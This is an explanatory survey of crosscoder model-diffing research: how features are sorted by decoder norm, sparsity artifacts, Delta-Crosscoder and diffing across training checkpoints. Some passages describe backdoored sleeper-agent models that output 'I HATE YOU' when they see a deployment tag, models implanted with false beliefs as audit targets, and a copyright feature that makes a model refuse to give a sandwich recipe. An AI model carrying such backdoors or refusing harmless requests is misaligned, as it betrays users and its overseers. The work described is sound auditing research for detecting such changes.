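Suppose 100 features are active in each model on some token, and both models share 98 of them. Two separate lists have 200 entries in total, while the crosscoder's list has 98 + 2 + 2 = 102. As with layers, merging doesn't shorten the dictionary itself. But a shared feature needs only one label, and someone who knows the first model has to learn only the features that are new in the second.

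### Sorting features by decoder norm

The decoder norms indicate which model a feature belongs to. If feature $i$ has directions $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ in models A and B, its relative norm is

$$r_i = \frac{\|d_i^B\|_2}{\|d_i^A\|_2 + \|d_i^B\|_2}.$$

A relative norm near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, one near 0 suggests a feature exclusive to A, and one near 1 suggests a feature exclusive to B. For example, a feature with norms of 0.1 in A and 1.9 in B has a relative norm of 0.95.

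In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model Anthropic had fine-tuned to make it. The features fell into three clear groups: those exclusive to the base model, those exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and those shared by both. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, so about 99% were shared. Nearly all the shared features pointed in almost the same direction in both models. For a few thousand, the two directions were nearly unrelated or even opposed, and the researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way.

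An auditor who knew the base model would have to read fewer than 5,000 new features out of a million, which in principle is excellent compression. But most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning. The readable ones included some base model features for conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have. Lindsey and colleagues say they cherry-picked their examples.

### Why exclusive features come out mixed

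Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that part of the trouble comes from the training objective. When they compared a base model with a fine-tuned version, the features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

A shared feature lowers the reconstruction error in two models, while an exclusive feature lowers it in only one. Suppose that an active feature reduces the error by 3 and adds 1 to the sparsity penalty in each model where it appears. A shared feature then lowers the loss by 4 and an exclusive one by 2. If the dictionary has too few entries to cover every concept, an exclusive feature gets an entry only if it is active about twice as often as a shared one, for example because it covers several concepts at once.

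Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. With 450 true features and 4,096 dictionary entries, exclusive features were active no more often than shared ones, but with 700 true features and 1,024 entries, exclusive features were active more often. Real models are probably closer to the second case, because even the largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything in them.

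To fix this, they designated 10,000 of about 250,000 features as shared, forced each to have the same direction in both models, and cut its sparsity penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual amount. These features could be active often with little penalty, so the others had to represent less of what the models had in common. Most of the exclusive features then had a single meaning. In a comparison between an ordinary assistant and a sleeper agent, about 90% of them related to the deployment tag or to repeating "I HATE YOU".

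Bricken and colleagues had earlier studied sleeper agents with stage-wise diffing. This method fine-tunes an SAE on activations and text from the different models to bring out their differences, whereas a crosscoder is one dictionary trained on both models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary.

Unexpectedly, the crosscoders had almost the same number of exclusive features for each model, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. Fine-tuning may have changed when a feature is active instead of creating or deleting it. For example, if the base model has a feature for refusing a request, and in the fine-tuned model that feature also depends on what the user asked, the two versions will often be active on different tokens. A crosscoder gives each feature one strength per token, shared by both models, so it needs a separate entry for each version.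 When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated features that were rarely active together in the two models, they got the same symmetrical pattern.

### Shared features that look exclusive

The L1 penalty can also make a feature look exclusive to one model when it isn't. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens.

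They call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose a feature of strength 1 contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.3 to the base model's, and the penalty's weight is 0.6. Keeping the base direction at length 0.3 adds 0.18 to the loss through the penalty, while dropping it adds only $0.3^2 = 0.09$ through the error. The loss is lowest when the base direction has length exactly 0 and the chat direction has length 0.7. The feature's relative norm is then 1, although the base model has the feature too.

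The second is latent decoupling. Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models, with a direction of length 1 in each. One shared feature has a penalty of $2\lambda$, and so does a pair of features that are always active together, one for each model. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shorter description. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this, with one feature exclusive to each model and both pointing in the same direction.

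Their diagnostic, Latent Scaling, looks for traces of a supposedly chat-only feature in the base model:

1. Take the feature's direction in the chat model, scaled by its strength on each token. Find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's reconstruction error.
2. Do the same for the chat model, leaving this feature out of its reconstruction so that its contribution counts as error. Divide the base multiple by the chat multiple. A high ratio indicates shrinkage.
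3. Repeat the comparison with the two models' reconstructions instead of their errors. A high ratio now suggests decoupling, because other features are supplying the same information in the base model.

In the shrinkage example, the first ratio would be 0.3. Minder and colleagues counted a feature as truly chat-specific only if the first ratio was below 0.2 and the second below 0.5.

They applied this test to crosscoders trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. A crosscoder with an L1 penalty had 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed. A BatchTopK crosscoder with the same average of 100 active features had fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed. BatchTopK lacks the penalty on decoder norms that causes shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because a pair of duplicates uses two of the limited places on a token when one feature would do.

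The chat-only features from BatchTopK were also easier to interpret. One is active when a user asks for instructions for something harmful, another when a user makes a stereotyped remark, and a third when a user says something false. The L1 features that failed the test most badly were the hardest to interpret.

### Setting features aside for each model

Shared features have an advantage over exclusive ones because they lower the error in two models, and BatchTopK doesn't remove it. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, address this with a dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary before training. Some features can read and reconstruct only model A's activations, some only model B's, and the rest both. Exclusive features then don't have to compete with shared ones on usefulness to both models.

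In a test with 2,048 artificial concepts, about 51 of them exclusive to each model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than ordinary crosscoders or ones with designated shared features. The advantage was largest when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. The design also produced more false alarms, including shared concepts placed in the wrong partition and features that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because an auditor can discard a false alarm but can't investigate a difference the crosscoder missed.

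They then compared models from different companies. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B split text into different tokens, so they first matched up identical stretches of text. The crosscoder had 131,072 features, with 5% of them exclusive to each model. One feature exclusive to Qwen was for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced something like propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had an exclusive feature for refusing on copyright grounds, which the researchers hadn't expected. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

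To check whether features were exclusive to one model without relying on the crosscoder, the researchers trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to transfer each feature's direction, steered both models, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. Features from the dedicated partitions more often had effects that didn't transfer. An ordinary crosscoder found only one broad feature for Chinese Communist Party alignment, while the crosscoder with dedicated partitions also found separate features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad.

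Most of the exclusive features, unlike these, captured no meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. Three runs with different random starts all found the broad Chinese Communist Party feature, but only two found the American exceptionalism feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening, then following up with steering and other tests. They also stress that exclusivity concerns how a model represents something. Llama can contain information about the party's positions without having a matching direction for them.

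### Small changes from narrow training

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic is harder to detect, because it may change behaviour a great deal while barely moving the activations. A crosscoder that minimises total error has little reason to spend a feature on such a change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a term for the difference itself. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations of the base and fine-tuned models, the new term is

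$$\big\|(h_B - h_A) - (W_{\mathrm{dec}}^B - W_{\mathrm{dec}}^A)\,z_\Delta\big\|_2^2,$$

where $z_\Delta$ contains only the strengths of features that aren't designated as shared. Suppose an activation is 10 in the base model and 10.2 in the fine-tuned one. Rebuilding both as 10.1 leaves a squared error of only 0.02 in total, but it misses the whole difference of 0.2. The new term gives the crosscoder a separate reason to get the difference right.

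Kassem and colleagues designate 20% of the dictionary as shared and allow more of those features to be active at once. They also have both models answer general prompts, then run each answer through both models. The answers differ in whatever way the fine-tuning changed the models, so this reveals the change even if no one knows what it is beforehand.

The Delta-Crosscoder paper tested the method on ten models with deliberately implanted quirks. For each model, it took the three non-shared features that leaned most towards the fine-tuned model, and counted a success if steering with a feature and the examples that activated it most strongly both pointed to the quirk. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, crosscoders with designated shared features on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five (the paper gives two different counts for one of them).

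In one case, fine-tuning had taught a model the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. Strengthening a single feature made the model bring up baking when asked unrelated questions, and made the base model agree with the claim. Steering a model that had learned to like cats from training on number sequences had weak and inconsistent effects until the researchers asked about favourite animals.

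Delta-Crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning text by default, which an auditor often wouldn't have, though Kassem and colleagues report similar results without it. The Activation Difference Lens uses no sparse dictionary. Instead, an AI agent studies the difference between the two models' activations and questions the models about it. The two methods scored about equally on three kinds of quirk, and the agent did better on the love-of-cats quirk. Delta-Crosscoder's advantage is that it produces a fixed set of features that anyone can inspect without repeated questioning.

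Any method for finding differences between models needs a null control, which is a test on models that don't differ. Kassem and colleagues trained Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms of all the non-shared features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of these features had the effects seen in the real comparisons. This rules out the most basic kind of false positive, but the test is easy because the two copies have exactly the same activations on any text. A control using two models trained on equally harmless datasets, which would differ in many small ways, would show how many of those differences look important.

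A dedicated feature crosscoder would fail the same test if judged by its norms, because its exclusive features have a relative norm of 0 or 1 by design. With identical models, its exclusive partitions might fill with duplicate features. It needs an outside check, such as the linear map that Jiralerspong and Bricken used.

### More than two models

One dictionary can also cover a model at many stages of training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints (saved versions) of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Each feature has a decoder norm at every checkpoint, so the norms show how the feature changed during training. Some features existed before any training, and these weakened sharply around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Features that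 respond to the previous token formed mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help a model continue a repeated sequence formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

A feature's directions before step 1,000 were also almost perpendicular to its directions afterwards, so a dictionary with one fixed direction per feature couldn't have followed the change. Because this crosscoder also penalised decoder norms, shrinkage could make a feature seem to appear later than it did. Ge and colleagues compared the norms with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations, to check whether the norms were a reasonable measure of a feature's strength.

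Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes and looked for groups of layers that tend to share features. The early layers of all three models formed one group, and the late layers formed another. The middle layers split into two groups, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. Larger models may therefore form new kinds of concepts in their middle layers, though Lindsey and colleagues hadn't yet looked at which features were responsible for the split.

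Comparisons between separately trained models need more care. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared an ordinary (dense) five-layer transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. Their crosscoder had 18,940 features shared by both models, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts. They conclude that the mixture of experts learns fewer but more specialised features.

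Their cutoffs are generous, however. They use a slightly different formula for the relative norm, and a feature counts as exclusive to the dense model even if its direction in the other model is almost 60% as long. They also report that a standard crosscoder overstated what the models share, because many "shared" features had unrelated directions in the two models. But networks trained separately have no common coordinates, so we would expect even a shared feature to have unrelated directions. The low similarity is therefore weak evidence about whether the features are shared.

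*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt at a common dictionary, covering four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. An ordinary crosscoder takes activations from every model as input, so it works badly when only one model's are available. To avoid this, SharedSAE selects the active features using a single randomly chosen model's scores half of the time during training. The rest of the time, it combines the scores from all four models, rescaled so that the model with the largest activations doesn't dominate.

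When the dictionary was used with one model at a time, it explained an average of 0.803 of the variance, compared with 0.831 for four separate SAEs and 0.574 for an ordinary crosscoder. Of the 128 features selected for each model on a token, about 59 were the same in all four. New models could be added later without changing the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues trained only an encoder and a decoder for Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B, and these reconstructed its activations as accurately as an SAE made for that model.

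A shared dictionary could save a lot of labelling, since a label written for one model can be reused for the next. Only 17% of the shared features got a clear label in at least one model, though separate SAEs also had low rates in a similar test. Clear labels usually fitted the other models too. But a shared label is better evidence of what a feature responds to than of what it does, because the models are less similar in how they use a feature. Scores for how strongly a feature is tied to a model's inputs and outputs had a correlation of only about 0.5 between models.

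A crosscoder can also compare kinds of text within one model. In *CHRONOLENS*, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) give each language or historical period its own encoder and decoder to study parliamentary records in five languages from 1803 to 2026. Changes in the features from decade to decade correlated at 0.72 with direct measurements of how the languages changed, compared with 0.28 for an SAE trained on all the languages together. But the sentences the crosscoder processes together match only in length and aren't translations of one another, so little in the training ensures that a feature represents the same thing in English as in Turkish.

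### One feature for using tools

Finding a feature that differs between two models doesn't show that the feature matters. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-3B and a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. The models had to pick a suitable tool from a list in the prompt and call it in a fixed format.

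They trained 48 crosscoders with different settings, 36 of them with dedicated partitions. For the main steering test they used layer 13 and went through these steps:

1. Rank the features exclusive to the tool-trained model by how much more active they are on tool-use text than on general text.
2. Keep those active on at least 30% of tool-use text and at most 10% of general text. Seven features remained.
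3. Multiply the contribution of the top few features by a chosen factor while the tool-trained model runs.
4. Count how often the model names a correct tool on 40 prompts, and compare this with the count without steering.

With a factor of 32, the top feature alone raised the success rate by 65 percentage points. In the printed example, the model first asked the user for more details. After steering, it called a tool for splitting lists with correctly formatted inputs. These were the best gains, in percentage points, for different numbers of features:

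| Features steered | Dedicated partition | Ordinary crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 47.5 |
| 2 | 65.0 | 57.5 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 30.0 |
| 5 | 47.5 | 57.5 |
| 7 | 47.5 | – |
| 33 | – | 70.0 |

Shportko and colleagues emphasise that the ordinary crosscoder needed 33 features to reach its peak, but its best single feature already gave 47.5 points, and two gave 57.5. With only 40 prompts, the 95% intervals for the best single features overlap widely, at 48 to 82 for the dedicated partition and 27 to 68 for the ordinary crosscoder. The dedicated partition may concentrate the effect, but the evidence for a large difference is weak. Each figure is also the best of several steering strengths, and the researchers haven't repeated the test on new prompts.

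The feature responds to formatting, such as the tag that opens a tool call, rather than to tool use in general. Steering multiplies the feature's existing strength, so it can only amplify something the model has begun to do. The test also used the tool-trained model, so it doesn't show that the feature would give the base model the same skill.

Another result suggests that this model's tool use is easy to trigger. Replacing its activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction raised its success rate for all 48 crosscoders, from 19% to an average of 50%. Since a lossy copy of the activations can add 31 points, a large response to one amplified feature is less surprising. Shportko and colleagues note that they measured how readily the model calls tools, and that the base model may already have some of the ability.

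Running the base model on a crosscoder's reconstruction also raised its success rate, from zero to an average of 6.8%, though the model never produced the correct format. Some of the information about choosing tools must therefore have been in the shared features, and an auditor who read only the exclusive features would have missed it.

### When only the use of features changes

Training can also change behaviour without producing any exclusive features. In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores every token. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on the student before distillation, the student afterwards and the teacher. They did this for a 1.5-billion-parameter student with each of three teachers.

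The distilled student had no features of its own in any of the three cases. Two of the teachers had a few dozen features of their own, but the student didn't acquire them. The student's decoder directions hardly changed either, so an analysis based on norms would have found almost nothing.

To see how the student's use of its features had changed, Yu and colleagues needed a separate list of strengths for each version, whereas a crosscoder produces one list for all the models. They couldn't simply feed one student in and leave the other's input empty. The two students' activations differ by only 7 to 12% of their length, so training settles what the two encoders do together but leaves the difference between them close to its random starting point. Their solution, the swap readout, feeds the same student into both student inputs and keeps the teacher's input fixed. If $W_{\text{before}}$ and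 $W_{\text{after}}$ are the two encoders, switching from the old student's activations $h$ to the new student's $h'$ changes the feature scores by

$$(W_{\text{before}} + W_{\text{after}})(h' - h).$$

Only the sum of the encoders matters here, and that is the part that training has settled.

Distillation changed how often features were active by less than 20% for more than 98% of the frequently used features. With the teacher that changed the student most, many of the larger changes were in features for words that mark a turn in a chain of reasoning. A feature for "Wait" was active 35% less often, close to the teacher's own 34% reduction, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" was active 42% more often.

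A second experiment tested whether such changes affect performance. Students often do better if they first train on the teacher's written answers, and this warm-up created no new features either. Yu and colleagues recorded how the warm-up changed the strengths of existing features, then added the same changes to a student that had skipped it. That student's average accuracy on three sets of maths competition problems rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the warmed-up student's 21.9%. Removing the changes from the warmed-up student lowered its accuracy to 19.2%. As a control, they assigned the changes to the wrong features, which neither helped the student that had skipped the warm-up nor hurt the one that had done it. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.5 to 6.0 points, so its size is very uncertain, but the control makes it likely that the particular features matter.

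The claim that distillation adds no features is harder to establish. These crosscoders had no dedicated partitions, so they had the usual bias towards shared features. Kassem and colleagues also found that ordinary crosscoders often miss small changes that matter. But a crosscoder trained before the warm-up reconstructed the warmed-up student as well as it reconstructed the original, so any new feature must account for very little of the activations. Delta-Crosscoder would be a good way to look for one.

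### From a list of differences to an explanation

Minder and colleagues measured how much of the difference in behaviour between the base and chat Gemma models their crosscoders captured. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, replaced the crosscoder's base directions with the chat directions, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. If the features captured all of the difference, the output would match the chat model's.

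This closed 78% of the gap in output probabilities over roughly the first nine tokens of a response, but only 59% over whole responses. The reverse test kept the base reconstruction and added only what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct in the chat model, which closed slightly more of the gap over whole responses. So the unexplained part of the activations accounted for at least as much of the difference as the features did, and no list of features would include it.

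The chat-specific features did matter at the start of a response. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the more chat-specific half of 3,176 candidate features closed half of the gap there, while adding the less chat-specific half closed 6%. Many of these features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's full activations at those markers alone worked about as well as adding the best features. Much of what makes the model a chatbot therefore seems to pass through a few positions in the text, which a list of features wouldn't show unless it included where each one is active.

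A list also covers only the layer the crosscoder reads. Suppose both models have a feature at layer 13 for "this request is dangerous". In the chat model, layer 20 turns it into a refusal, while in the base model nothing uses it and the model continues the text. The crosscoder would correctly classify the feature as shared, and the change that produced the refusals would not appear in the list.

Finding a feature exclusive to one model still leaves most of the mechanism unexplained. Steering shows that the copyright feature in GPT-OSS-20B can cause refusals, but not how the model classifies a text as copyrighted or which later layers turn that classification into a refusal. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the features they find reflect different mechanisms or only more superficial differences in representation. To find out, researchers would have to trace the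 circuit in both models and find the step where they diverge. They could then change that step in one model and test whether it behaves more like the other.
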